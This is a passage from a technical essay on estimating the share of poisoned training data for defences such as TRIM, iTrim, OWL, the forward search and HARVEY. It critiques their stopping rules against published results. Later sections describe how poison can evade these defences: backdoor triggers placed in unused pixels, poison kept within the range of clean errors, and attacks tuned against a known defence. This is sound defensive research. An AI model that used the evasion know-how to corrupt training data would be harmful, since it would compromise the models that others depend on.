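1. **Separation.** Poisoned points have clearly higher losses than clean ones, both under the clean fit and under the fits near it. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues show how much a gap can help, using a different rule that looks for the subset whose errors look most normal. With 400 observations, 30% of them outliers, the rule counted 41 too many as good on average when the outliers began right at the edge of the good data. When there was a gap of one to three standard deviations, it was off by less than one. With 20% outliers, the error without a gap was only about five.

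2. **Trimming finds the right subset.** At each assumed rate, the algorithm removes poison before clean data. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, simulated 400 observations with a fifth of them one standard deviation above the largest good value. The ordinary mean was off by 0.78 standard deviations, while least trimmed squares, given the right number of good points, was off by 0.001. But this was a single mean, for which a computer can easily find the best subset. TRIM has no such guarantee in regression.

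3. **Clean losses have no long tail.** The highest clean loss sets the slope just after the bend. Among 960 clean records with normal errors, it would be about 0.03, which gives a slope of −0.03 after the bend, compared with −0.52 before it. If a few genuine patients had losses near 0.5, the steep part would continue past ε.

4. **The rate is large enough to see on the grid.** Poison raises the untrimmed loss by (b−a)ε, which is 0.02 at a rate of 4% but only 0.0005 at 0.1%. With normal errors, trimming the worst 2% of a clean data set lowers the loss by about 0.0004 anyway. On a grid with steps of 0.02, a rate of 0.1% would be very hard to tell from no poison.

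5. **The defender knows what counts as a small change.** In the table, the loss falls by about 0.01 per step before the bend and by at most 0.0004 after it, so any threshold between these values would work. The right threshold depends on the units, since multiplying all answers by ten multiplies the squared losses by 100. It also depends on how much the clean losses vary, which the defender cannot measure directly without clean data.

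6. **The attacker does not adapt.** An attacker who expects the defender to look for a bend can choose poison whose losses run gradually down to the clean level, which leaves no jump to find.

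## iTrim and its stopping rule

Müller and colleagues designed iTrim to find the bend automatically. It runs TRIM at several assumed rates, compares the training losses of neighbouring runs and picks a rate at which the loss has almost stopped falling. The defender supplies three numbers instead of the poisoning rate: the largest rate worth considering (εmax), the number of rates to try (r), and a threshold t below which a change in the loss counts as small.

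### The algorithm

In their main experiment, Müller and colleagues set εmax to 0.14 and r to 6. With these values, iTrim works as follows.

1. Compute the candidate rates εmax × j/(r−1) for j = 0, 1, …, r−1. This gives 0, 0.028, 0.056, 0.084, 0.112 and 0.14.
2. For each candidate, run TRIM on the whole contaminated set with ε̂ equal to that candidate, and save the points that TRIM keeps.
3. Refit the model to those points and record its training loss, L(k) for the k-th candidate.
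4. Choose the smallest candidate whose loss differs from that of the candidate before it by less than t. In symbols, this is the first one with |L(k) − L(k−1)| < t.
5. Run TRIM once more at the chosen rate and return the points it keeps.

Müller and colleagues allowed each TRIM run at most 20 fits of the model, so one use of iTrim takes at most 146 fits, counting the refits and the final run. On six processor cores, iTrim took 1.6 minutes on average. They consider that negligible next to the months or years it can take to collect a data set. I agree for small regression models, but 146 fits of a model that takes days to train would take months of computing.

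They also write that εmax can be as large as the defender likes without affecting the result, but this is true only if r grows with it. If the defender raised εmax to 0.50 and left r at 6, the candidates would be 0.10 apart, and iTrim could not distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 9%. The defender would also have to change t, because a wider step removes more points and so lowers the loss by more.

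### Setting the threshold

Müller and colleagues define t as the steepest slope of the training-loss curve to the right of the bend, where only clean points are left. Because the candidates are evenly spaced, iTrim compares differences in loss without dividing by the step width. The definition is circular as a way to set t, because a defender who could tell which part of the curve lies to the right of the bend would already know the poisoning rate.

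They chose t by experiment, settling on 0.001 after finding that values between 0.05 and 0.0001 performed comparably on their 26 data sets. Müller adds in his doctoral thesis, *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (2022), that they used this one value for every data set to imitate real conditions, because tuning t to each one would require evaluation data that a defender lacks. However, they chose the value using the same 26 data sets on which they then tested iTrim, so their results don't show how well 0.001 works on data that played no part in choosing it.

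A single threshold can work only if losses from different data sets are on the same scale, so Müller and colleagues scale every answer to lie between 0 and 1, as Jagielski and colleagues had done. A point whose answer is as wrong as possible then has a loss of 1 in any data set. They also scale the input features to this range. This stops features with large units from dominating models that depend on distances between inputs or penalise large coefficients, though it doesn't change the units of the loss.

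Data sets can still differ in noise after scaling. If the errors on clean records were normally distributed with a mean square of 0.03, ten times the typical value in these experiments, each step of the grid up to 0.14 would lower the loss by more than 0.001 even without poison. No candidate would then pass the test. Noise at this level is realistic, since Müller and colleagues report an MSE of 0.051 for an unpoisoned neural network in one experiment. They write that iTrim "deteriorates to Trim" when t is too small, which suggests that the program uses εmax if no candidate passes.

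The wide tolerance reported for iTrim is hard to reconcile with its formula. Each step of the grid removes at most 2.7% of the points. If predictions stay between 0 and 1, each point's squared error is at most 1, so a step can lower the mean squared error by at most about 0.027. With t = 0.05, the first comparison would therefore always count as a small change, and iTrim would choose 0.028 whatever the true rate. With 100 poisoned records for every 1,000 clean ones, at least 70 poisoned records would remain.

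Dividing the differences by the step width would turn them into slopes and make 0.05 a sensible threshold, because the curve's slope in the worked example is about −0.5 before the bend and about −0.02 just after it. But a threshold of 0.001 would then be too small for that curve. The reported tolerance may reflect very low training losses after the bend, or a program that differs from the printed formula.

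### What the printed rule returns

In the worked example with normal errors on the clean records, the loss falls by about 0.01 at each of the two steps up to the true rate of 0.04, then by only 0.0004 between 0.04 and 0.06. With t = 0.001, this is the first drop below the threshold, and the rule returns the later of the two rates, 0.06, which is one step past the bend.

The same thing happens with the Warfarin curve that Müller and colleagues use to explain their method. They describe 0.04 as the correct choice, but the formula gives 0.06.

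The formula also cannot return zero, because the candidate ε̂ = 0 has no predecessor to compare it with. The smallest possible estimate is the first positive candidate, so iTrim always removes some good records from an unpoisoned data set, although Müller and colleagues require that a defence not spoil unpoisoned data.

Returning the earlier of the two neighbouring candidates would solve both problems. The estimate would be 0.04 in the worked example and zero for an unpoisoned data set with little noise. Müller and colleagues may have intended this and made an off-by-one error in the index, but Müller repeats the formula unchanged in his thesis. Neither publication explains what the program does with the first candidate, and the released code may treat it differently.

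The extra step does have one advantage, since it may remove some poisoned points that TRIM missed. TRIM does not rank points perfectly, so even at the true rate it may keep a few poisoned points that happen to fit the model.

### The test on 26 data sets

Müller and colleagues took three data sets from Jagielski and colleagues and 23 from two public collections. The smallest has 1,030 records, and they cut the largest down to 10,000. They gave a random 25% of each data set to the attacker, used 60% for training and kept 15% for testing. The attacker, who could not see the training data or the model, ran Flip on the 25% to produce poison at rates of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, as a fraction of the number of clean training records.

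They then applied iTrim, with εmax set to 0.14, and ordinary TRIM, with its assumed rate fixed at 0.14, to each of the 156 resulting training sets. They did this with seven kinds of regression model, four linear and three non-linear, for a total of 2,184 experiments. They measured success by dividing each model's error on clean test data by the error of the same kind of model trained without poison.

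iTrim's median performance across the models was better than fixed TRIM's at every poisoning rate, though its lead narrowed as the rate rose. On individual data sets, iTrim was better in almost every case. Müller and colleagues attribute the lead to iTrim's more accurate estimate of the poisoning rate, but they report only test errors, not the rates iTrim chose.

The printed rule can be used to calculate what iTrim would choose on this grid. The table assumes that every clean record has a loss of 0.003 and every poisoned one a loss of 0.5, as in the simplest version of the worked example, and that TRIM removes all the poison before any clean data. The last two columns show how many of every 1,000 clean records each defence would discard.

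| True rate | Rate iTrim chooses | Clean records lost: iTrim | Clean records lost: TRIM at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 27 | 123 |
| 0.02 | 0.056 | 34 | 105 |
| 0.04 | 0.084 | 41 | 88 |
| 0.06 | 0.112 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.08 | 0.112 | 29 | 53 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 35 | 35 |

None of the positive true rates is on the grid, so iTrim would overestimate even if it stopped at the first candidate above the true rate. Under the printed rule it goes one step further, and at true rates of 0.02 and 0.04 its estimate is more than twice the true rate. It still discards far fewer clean records than fixed TRIM at low rates, and at 0.10 the two defences are identical. This matches the pattern Müller and colleagues found. iTrim could therefore have done better than fixed TRIM in this comparison even with quite poor estimates of the poisoning rate.

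The comparison also favors iTrim because the fixed rate of 0.14 is higher than every true rate in the experiment. Müller and colleagues justify this rate by arguing that a defender who has to guess would rather guess too high. But a defender might equally guess 0.10 or 0.05, and Müller and colleagues did not test whether iTrim beats either rate.

They also did not test TRIM with the true poisoning rate. Jagielski and colleagues had done so, but with other attacks and only on linear models. Including that test here would have shown how much accuracy a defender loses by not knowing the rate. The comparison with a model trained on clean data cannot isolate this loss, because the difference in accuracy also reflects any mistakes TRIM makes in ranking the points.

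The evaluation also lacks a comparison with cross-validation. Müller and colleagues ruled it out for choosing ε̂ without testing it, but they used it to choose the regression models' other settings on the poisoned training sets, even though the validation splits there also contain poison.

The most important limitation is that iTrim was tested against Flip, whose points clearly conflict with similar clean records and have very high losses. That is the easiest case for a rule based on a sudden drop in loss. Müller and colleagues implemented StatP but used it only to compare attacks, not to test iTrim. They also did not test iTrim against the optimised attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, which work on linear models, or against an attacker who knows how iTrim sets its rate.

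### The Warfarin case

Müller and colleagues report iTrim's results in most detail for the Warfarin data with 2% poison. The table gives each model's mean absolute error in the predicted dose. A predicted dose is acceptable if it is within 20% of the correct dose, and the last two columns show how far the number of patients with an acceptable dose fell compared with the clean model. A negative figure means the number rose.

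| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim | Fall in acceptable doses: poisoned | Fall in acceptable doses: with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 21.3% | −0.8% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | −1.1% | −0.8% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | 21.1% | 0.5% |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | 11.4% | −2.8% |
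| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | 22.3% | 1.1% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | 14.1% | 2.9% |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 21.1% | 0.0% |

iTrim undid nearly all the damage, bringing the median error down from 11.07 to 8.51, almost its clean value. Support vector regression recovered least, with an error 3% above its clean value. The neural network did slightly better with poison and iTrim than on clean data. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, and they could equally explain some of the other small gaps in the table.

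These results do not show that iTrim estimated the rate correctly. If it used the same grid and rule as in the main experiment, it probably chose 0.056, nearly three times the true rate, and removed about 34 of every 1,000 clean records. The error still returned to its clean level, so overestimating by a few percentage points seems to do little harm on this data set.

A defender could also have used Huber regression instead of iTrim here. It had an error of 8.46 on the poisoned data with no other defence, and of the other six models, only kernel ridge had a lower error with iTrim. Müller objects that Huber regression has its own setting, the size at which an error starts to count as large, and that tuning it on poisoned data runs into the same difficulty as choosing ε̂. Huber regression is also less reliable against the stronger attacks of Jagielski and colleagues.

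### Later work

In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) turn to classification and drop iTrim's threshold. They train a classifier on the contaminated data and compute the probability it gives to each record's own label. They sort the records by this probability, find where the sorted values rise most steeply, and remove every record below that point. They then retrain and repeat until the result settles. The share of records removed is the estimate of the poisoning rate, and the defender does not have to set a threshold.

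Müller's thesis reports the estimated rates for this method, but not for iTrim. The tests used seven data sets, each with 100 to 300 clean training records, and a strong attack that optimises each poisoned point. At a true rate of 5%, the estimates averaged 5.7% and ranged from 3.7% to 7.1% across the data sets. With no poison, they averaged 1.9%. A sorted list always has a steepest point, so this method, like iTrim's printed rule, removes some records even when none are poisoned.

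No independent group appears to have published a replication of iTrim. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe Flip in their 2026 review of attacks on regression, but their review of defences covers TRIM and several others without mentioning iTrim. They object that most of these defences assume a known poisoning rate, an assumption iTrim was meant to remove. Their own defence, BayesClean, avoids this assumption by rejecting points according to how uncertain a Bayesian model's predictions are.

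## Other rules for finding the bend

iTrim's fixed threshold is only one way to turn a training-loss curve into an estimate. The worked example with normal clean errors can serve as a test for the alternatives, because its true poisoning rate is 0.04 by construction.

### The sharpest turn

An obvious choice is the place where the curve turns most sharply. Mathematicians measure this by curvature, which for a smooth curve f at the point x is

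f″(x) / (1 + f′(x)²)^1.5.

The numerator is large where the slope changes quickly, and the denominator corrects for steepness. This correction treats one unit on the horizontal axis as equal to one unit on the vertical axis, which makes sense for a shape drawn on paper but not for a plot of loss against a rate. Changing the units of the loss stretches the curve vertically and can move the point of greatest curvature.

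In the worked example, with answers between 0 and 1 and slopes computed from neighbouring grid points, the curvature is 22 at ε̂ = 0.04 and 0.4 at 0.06. Rescaling the same answers to run from 0 to 10 makes every squared loss 100 times as large. The curvature is then 0.13 at 0.04 and 5.3 at 0.06, so the rule picks 0.06 instead.

Kneedle, which Satopää and colleagues published in 2011 for finding bends in plots of computer performance, avoids this problem. It smooths the curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and draws a straight line between the curve's two ends. The estimate is the rate at which the curve lies furthest below the line. In the worked example, this gap is 0.56 at ε̂ = 0.04, compared with 0.27 at 0.02 and 0.38 at 0.06, so Kneedle finds the right rate. Because the axes are rescaled, it does so in any units.

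However, a curve that flattens gradually also has a point where it lies furthest below the line. Suppose none of the records are poisoned and the errors are normally distributed with the same mean square as before. The trimmed loss then falls smoothly from 0.0030 to 0.0019 as ε̂ rises from 0 to 0.10, and the gap is again largest at ε̂ = 0.04. If the defender extends the grid to 0.20, the largest gap moves to 0.06.

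Kneedle has a sensitivity setting that rejects a bend if the gap does not shrink enough afterwards. At its usual value of 1, it rejects the false bend on the shorter grid but accepts the one on the longer grid.

Dewaskar and colleagues used Kneedle for a different problem, choosing the number of clusters in data on 531 cells of seven types. They first reweighted the data with OWL, their method for handling outliers, at a range of assumed rates. Kneedle chose the correct number, seven, when the assumed rate was between 0.35 and 0.55. It chose six or eight at lower rates and four or five at higher ones.

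### One line or two

A two-segment regression fits the two straight lines that Müller and colleagues saw in the training-loss curve:

L(ε̂) = a + bε̂ + c × max(0, ε̂ − τ).

The slope is b before the break τ and b + c after it. For each candidate τ, the defender fits a, b and c by least squares, then takes the τ with the smallest total squared error as the estimate. Changing the units of the loss multiplies all these errors by the same factor, so it does not change the estimate.

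The defender can also fit a single line to the curve and conclude that there is no poison if the second segment adds little. The usual test computes

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(N − 4)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the squared errors of the one-line and two-line fits and N is the number of candidate rates. If F is above a critical value, the test favours two lines. The table gives the results for the worked example and for the same data without poison, on a grid from 0 to 0.10.

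| Data | Candidate rates | Best break | F | Critical value (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% poison | 6 | 0.04 | 2,200 | 19 |
| No poison | 6 | 0.04 | 7.4 | 19 |
| No poison | 11 | 0.03 | 33 | 4.7 |

The test gives the right answer in both cases with six candidate rates, but with eleven it finds 3% poison in a clean data set. This happens because trimming clean data produces a gentle curve, not a straight line, and a finer grid makes the curvature easier to detect. The test also assumes that the points on the curve have independent errors, although they all come from the same records, and it does not correct for having searched for the best break.

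A poisoned data set gives a far larger F than a clean one here, so the statistic is informative. But the defender needs to compare it with the values clean data would produce, and these depend on how the clean losses vary.

### OWL

These rules are hard to calibrate partly because the training loss keeps falling after all the poison has been removed. Optimistically weighted likelihood (OWL) replaces the loss with a quantity that should reach zero and stay there.

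Instead of deleting records, OWL gives each one a weight. All n weights start at 1/n, and the assumed rate limits how far they can move in total:

½ Σ |wᵢ − 1/n| ≤ ε̂.

The left side is the total variation distance between the weighted data and the original data. OWL can therefore move a share ε̂ of the total weight from some records to others, whereas TRIM gives equal weight to all the records it keeps.

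For each assumed rate, OWL looks for the weights and model parameters that bring the data closest to the model. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

1. Choose starting values for the model's parameters.
2. Find the permitted weights that minimise the divergence between the weighted data and the current model. Kinds of record that are more common in the data than the model predicts lose weight, and those that are less common gain it.
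3. Refit the model by maximum likelihood, counting each record according to its weight.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Neither the second nor the third step can increase the divergence, but the procedure, like TRIM, may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

Let g(ε̂) denote the smallest divergence at an assumed poisoning rate ε̂. With unlimited data, g is positive when ε̂ is below ε0, the smallest poisoning rate compatible with the model, because no permitted weights can make the data match the model. At ε0 and above, a perfect match is possible, so g is zero. Dewaskar and colleagues estimate ε0 by computing g on a grid, smoothing the result and choosing among the points of greatest curvature. Changing the units of the data does not affect this choice, because the shape of g stays the same.

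The less likely the poison is under the model, the more sharply g bends. For the data set with 90% zeros and 10% positive values, if the model gives positive values a probability of 5%, g is 0.0207 at ε̂ = 0, 0.0081 at 0.02, 0.0010 at 0.04 and zero at 0.05. It flattens gradually and has no corner. If the model instead gives positive values a probability of one in a million, g falls in almost a straight line from 1.06 at ε̂ = 0 to zero at 0.10, where it has a sharp corner.

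For regression, Dewaskar and colleagues use a simpler version of OWL, for which they have no theory. Its weight step minimises

Σ wᵢ log wᵢ − Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability density that the model gives to the recorded answer. This version does not estimate how densely the data are spread, so the quantity it minimises is no longer a divergence and has no floor at zero. Once the poison has lost its weight, OWL can still lower the total by moving weight from clean records with large errors to clean records with small ones. Its curve should therefore keep falling after the bend, much like the training loss.

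### How well OWL's estimate works

Dewaskar and colleagues tested OWL by corrupting data themselves. For linear regression, they used two datasets: 1,000 simulated records with ten input variables, and measurements of how strongly 5,012 chemical compounds act on a protein. They replaced some answers with values three times as large as the largest in the training set, positive or negative. They also tested OWL with logistic regression on simulated data, handwritten digits and spam emails, and with clustering models. They ran each simulation 50 times.

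OWL was almost equally accurate whether it used the rate chosen from its curve or the true rate. In linear regression, it was competitive with the better of two other robust methods, one of which also used the true rate.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that the estimated rates were right. The comparison measured only the accuracy of the fitted models, and OWL may work well over a wide range of assumed rates. The corruption was also easy to detect, since an answer three times as large as any genuine one should produce a clear bend under almost any rule. Another simulation, which fits a normal distribution, used only the true rate, so it does not test the estimate.

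OWL also gave a plausible result on real data with natural outliers, from a study of small loans in Mexico. The aim was to estimate how access to credit affected the profits of 16,560 households. An ordinary regression estimated a loss of $4.55 per fortnight, but removing a single household changed this to a gain of $0.40. Dewaskar and colleagues ran OWL at 50 rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. The most prominent bend was at 0.005, where the estimated effect was a gain of $0.60. The estimate changed rapidly at lower rates and was stable at higher ones.

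A defender could make the same check by plotting a model's coefficients or predictions against ε̂ to see where they settle. This would not independently confirm the bend, because the same outliers cause both the bend and the instability. No one knows the true share of bad records in the loan data, either. OWL reduced the weight of roughly 1% of households, so counting those households would give an estimate twice as high as the bend does.

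### Trimmed-likelihood curves

Statisticians chose trimming levels from plots long before anyone applied the idea to poisoning. In 2011, García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues proposed one such method for cluster analysis in *Exploring the Number of Groups in Robust Model-Based Clustering*. Their algorithm, TCLUST, divides the data into k groups and leaves out the worst-fitting points, which make up a fixed share of the data. For each k, they plot the highest likelihood the algorithm reaches against the share it trims.

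They choose the smallest number of groups, k, for which adding another group gains almost nothing, except perhaps at low trimming levels. They then choose the lowest trimming level from which that gain stays close to zero. This rule finds where the curves for k and k + 1 groups meet, rather than a bend in either curve. The gain cannot fall below zero, because the extra group can be left empty, whereas the training loss has no floor of this kind.

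The *ctlcurves* page in their software's R documentation also gives a simple elbow rule. After choosing k, the user sets the trimming level at the point where the curve's fast initial rise stops.

Both rules leave the user to decide how small a gain counts as zero. In their 2023 paper, García-Escudero and colleagues replace that judgement with a parametric bootstrap, a simulation run for a given k and trimming level.

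1. Fit TCLUST to the data, and record how much the likelihood rises with one more group.
2. Draw 100 artificial data sets from the fitted groups, adding the trimmed points back unchanged.
3. Compute the gain from one more group in each artificial data set.
4. Reject this k and trimming level if fewer than 10% of the artificial gains exceed the real one.

In one test, they generated 1,000 points, with 900 in four normal clusters, 20 spread evenly over a small rectangle, and 80 spread evenly over a large one. The bootstrap accepted six groups with no trimming, five with 7.5% trimmed, and four with 10% trimmed. The paper's text gives 5% instead of 7.5%, but its table of results shows 5% as rejected.

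All three answers are reasonable, because the two odd sets of points could be either small groups or outliers. García-Escudero and colleagues leave the choice between them to the user, who may know what the data mean. For a defender, the same ambiguity means the poisoning rate could be anything from 0% to 10%.

A similar simulation could calibrate the two-line test for regression. The defender would generate clean datasets from the fitted model, run TRIM on each one and count how often F is at least as large as in the real data. The result would be reliable only if the simulated errors varied like the errors in the real clean data.

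### The Old Faithful test

In *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers*, Iannaccio and Vichi applied two plotting methods to 272 observations of the Old Faithful geyser. The first, trimmed-likelihood curves, clearly supported two clusters but had no clear elbow for choosing the trimming level.

The second method used the local outlier factor, a score that compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Iannaccio and Vichi plotted the scores in increasing order and found a prominent elbow at 1.38. Using that score as the cutoff would label 16 points, or 5.9% of the data, as outliers, which they consider implausibly many for such a small and clean data set.

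Their method flagged five points. For comparison, they set the trimming level to 1.8% and raised the local outlier factor cutoff to 1.70 so that each of these methods also flagged five. Trimming and their method agreed on four of the five.

Nobody knows which of the 272 observations are true outliers, if any, so the test cannot establish that 16 is wrong and five is right. The comparison also favours Iannaccio and Vichi's own method. But it shows that the elbow depends heavily on what the analyst plots, since the same data gave a prominent elbow in one plot and none in the other. The calculation for Kneedle showed that a bend can also appear in clean data.

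### The forward search

The forward search starts with a small set of trusted points and adds the rest gradually. Anthony Atkinson and Marco Riani described it for regression in a 2000 book. *Introduction to the Forward Search philosophy of data analysis*, from RoSA, a robust-statistics group at the University of Parma, gives the same reason for using it as for using TRIM, which is that outliers distort the model the analyst needs in order to detect them.

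For regression, the search runs roughly as follows.

1. Find a small subset whose fitted model has the lowest median squared error over the whole data set. The median ignores the largest errors, so the outliers have little influence on this choice.
2. Fit the model to the subset and compute the error of every point.
3. Form a new subset, one point larger, from the points with the smallest errors.
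4. Repeat until the subset includes all the data.

*The forward search* (Atkinson, Riani and Cerioli, 2010) describes the method as flexible trimming determined by the data. As the subset grows, the analyst monitors the model's coefficients, test statistics and errors for sudden changes. Any outliers tend to enter the subset near the end.

The most useful quantity for estimating the poisoning rate is the minimum deletion residual, which is the smallest error among the points still outside the subset, adjusted for the uncertainty of the fit. It shows the gap between clean and poisoned losses directly, whereas the training loss averages that gap over all the points. In the worked example, the largest clean error is about 3.2 standard deviations and every poisoned error is about 13. When the first poisoned point enters after the 960 clean ones, the minimum deletion residual has already jumped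 fourfold, while the average loss rises only from 0.0030 to 0.0035.

RoSA's *Forward search in linear regression with automatic outlier detection procedure* describes how to turn this into a rule. The program first looks for a signal, such as three consecutive values above a threshold. It then compares the values with envelopes, which are the ranges expected for clean data sets of increasing size. The number of points before the first clear outlier is the estimated size of the clean set, and the remaining share is the estimated poisoning rate. If there is no signal, the estimated rate is zero.

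The envelopes allow a comparison with clean data, which a simple elbow rule does not. The largest error in a clean data set grows with the number of records, so a fixed cutoff that suits 100 records will produce false alarms with 10,000. In 2009, Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli introduced a version of the forward search as a formal outlier test. They compared it with the best existing tests on both false alarms and detection of real outliers, because earlier work had suggested that one popular procedure might find "outliers everywhere".

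This calibration assumes a distribution for the clean errors, usually a normal one. If the errors for genuine patients have a longer tail than that, the search can report some of those patients' records as outliers. Similar poisoned records can also be harder to detect as a group, because once a few enter the subset, they pull the fit towards the others and shrink the others' errors. The search also refits the model each time it adds a point, so 1,040 records take about a thousand fits, which is quick for linear regression but impractical for a large neural network.

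## When the bend is missing or in the wrong place

Elbow rules and the forward search work only if poisoned records have clearly larger errors than clean ones. Some attacks produce poisoned records without large errors, and in some data sets many clean records have large errors too. The training-loss curve may then have no bend, or it may bend at a rate that has little to do with the attack.

### Models that fit the poison

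StatP's poison points lie in empty corners of the input space, so a flexible model can fit them along with the clean data. When Müller and colleagues added StatP poison to a neural network's training data at a rate of 10%, the network's mean squared error on test data rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. The attack does more damage to linear models, which cannot fit points in a distant corner without changing their predictions elsewhere.

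These figures are test errors, not training losses. But a network that fits the StatP points leaves few high-loss points to trim, so its training-loss curve should be almost flat, and an elbow rule would detect little or no poison. For this attack the mistake does little harm, because the network still predicts ordinary cases almost as well as before.

Backdoor attacks exploit the same flexibility. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analyse binary classification with correctly labelled clean data. They define a model family's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that it can label arbitrarily while still classifying clean data correctly. If the capacity for inputs with a trigger is zero, no backdoor attack can fully succeed, and if it is at least one, some attack can. Linear classifiers have spare capacity whenever the clean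 data leave some directions of the input space unused. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are almost always blank, so a model can associate a mark there with any label.

Manoj and Blum tried this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using an X in the corner as the trigger. At poisoning rates from 5% to 30%, the trigger worked on almost every test image. Yet the network misclassified only 1% of its training examples at each rate, the same as without poison, so a defender would have seen no sign of the attack in the training error.

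### Poison that resembles clean data

An attacker can also keep the poison's errors within the range of the clean ones. In the worked example, with 960 clean records, normally distributed errors and 40 poisoned records, the attacker could make every poisoned answer only two standard deviations too high. About 44 clean records would then have larger errors than the poisoned ones, so TRIM with the correct rate of 4% would remove 40 clean records and no poison, and the fit would be slightly worse than without a defence. The sorted losses would have no gap between clean and poisoned records, so the curve would have no bend at 4%.

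Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observed the same failure in a synthetic example, where TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. The resulting model was further from the clean one than a model trained on the whole poisoned data set. They then tested attacks that balanced damage against avoiding detection in different ways, using four real data sets, including ones on loans and house prices. The defences were TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a filter for points with an unusual effect on training.

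When the attack gave most weight to avoiding detection, most defences increased the test error compared with no defence. Against attacks that aimed only at damage, some defences helped at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%, but did harm at higher rates. The defences generally did even worse with neural networks.

Less detectable poison also does less damage per point, so an attacker needs more of it. This partly explains why defences could do worse than no defence, since there was less damage to undo. However, the attacker in these tests knew the training data and the model but not the defence. An attacker who knew the defender would look for a bend could probably do better.

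### Backdoors with low loss

With backdoors, the poisoned examples often have lower losses than the clean ones. A trigger is a simple feature that always appears with the same label, so a network tends to learn it before it learns to tell the real classes apart. Removing the examples with the highest losses then removes clean data and raises the poisoning rate. If the true rate is 10% and the defender removes half the data, all of it clean, 20% of the remaining data is poisoned.

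This happened in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025). One defence they tested, DBD, treats the half of the data with the highest loss as suspect. They poisoned 10% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, using each of five attacks in turn. In every case, 19% to 20% of the half that DBD classified as clean was poisoned.

If every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, the curve for a fixed model would bend at ε̂ = 1 − ε, or at 90% for a poisoning rate of 10%. No defender would look for a bend there, so it is better to start from the lowest losses. In 2021, Yige Li and co-authors introduced anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside a fixed share of the examples with the lowest losses and trains the model to unlearn them. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, it stopped most attacks, but average accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell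 from 57% to 47%.

A fixed share brings back the problem of choosing a rate. A fixed loss threshold doesn't separate poisoned examples from clean ones well, because some clean examples are also easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, therefore trains a model to be as good as possible at the backdoor and as bad as possible at everything else.

1. Train a network on all the data for a short time. Put the half with the lowest losses in a suspect set and the rest in a clean set.
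2. Train a new network on the suspect set, and make it unlearn the examples in the clean set.
3. Use this network to divide all the data again. An example is suspect if the network gives its recorded label a probability above one half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, each time training on the half of the suspect set with the lowest losses.
5. Use the network from the first round to rescue clean examples from the final suspect set, and train the final model on everything that is now in the clean set.

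HARVEY found over 98% of the poisoned examples in every test, and after their removal no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The size of the suspect set is also an estimate of the poisoning rate, although Zhao and Wressnegger do not present it as one. For the five attacks with a true rate of 10%, their figures imply estimates of 10.0% to 11.2% on Tiny-ImageNet and 12% to 20% on CIFAR-10, an easier collection of photographs. The estimates are too high because HARVEY also discards clean examples, though this barely reduces the final model's accuracy. The main experiments do not include an unpoisoned data set, so they do not show how much HARVEY would remove from one.

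A defender still has to know whether the poisoned points have high or low losses. HARVEY would be a poor choice against Flip, whose points have high losses, and TRIM is a poor choice against an easily learned trigger.

### Robust training loss

Manoj and Blum propose making backdoor examples hard to fit again by measuring a robust loss instead of the ordinary one. The robust loss counts an example as wrong if some small change to the input makes the model misclassify it. Adversarial training tries to minimise this loss by altering each training image in the most damaging way it can find and training on the altered image.

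Suppose a poisoned image shows a 7 with a faint X in the corner and is labeled 0. It differs only slightly from a clean 7 without the X. A robust model must give both images the same label, so it cannot fit both the clean 7s and the poisoned ones. As long as clean 7s are in the majority, most of the poisoned images remain errors.

The table shows the results for MNIST when the attacker's target label was 0. All figures are shares of the training images.

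| Poisoning rate | Errors after ordinary training | Errors after adversarial training | Robust loss after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 1% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 1% | 33% | 41% |

The robust loss rises with the poisoning rate, and Manoj and Blum suggest using it as a warning sign. The adversarially trained network's ordinary errors look even more useful for estimating the rate. Subtracting the 2% that occur without poison leaves 5%, 15%, 20% and 31%, almost exactly the true rates. Results for the other nine target labels were very similar.

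But a defender without clean data would not know the 2% baseline. On MNIST the baseline is small enough to ignore, and Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a network can become robust on its clean version. Where even clean data produce many robust errors, a few per cent of poison would be hard to tell from an unusually difficult data set. The method also assumes that the trigger is one of the small changes the defender allows for. A large sticker or an added object would not qualify, and a robust model could learn it as easily as an ordinary one.

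### Long tails in clean data

A false bend can appear in data that nobody has poisoned. Suppose the clean losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which small losses are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. The quantile function is q(u) = −ln(1−u), and for a fixed model the average loss after trimming is

L(ε̂) = 1 + ε̂ ln ε̂ / (1−ε̂).

| Assumed rate | Trimmed loss | Drop from the previous rate |
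|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | |
| 0.02 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| 0.04 | 0.866 | 0.054 |
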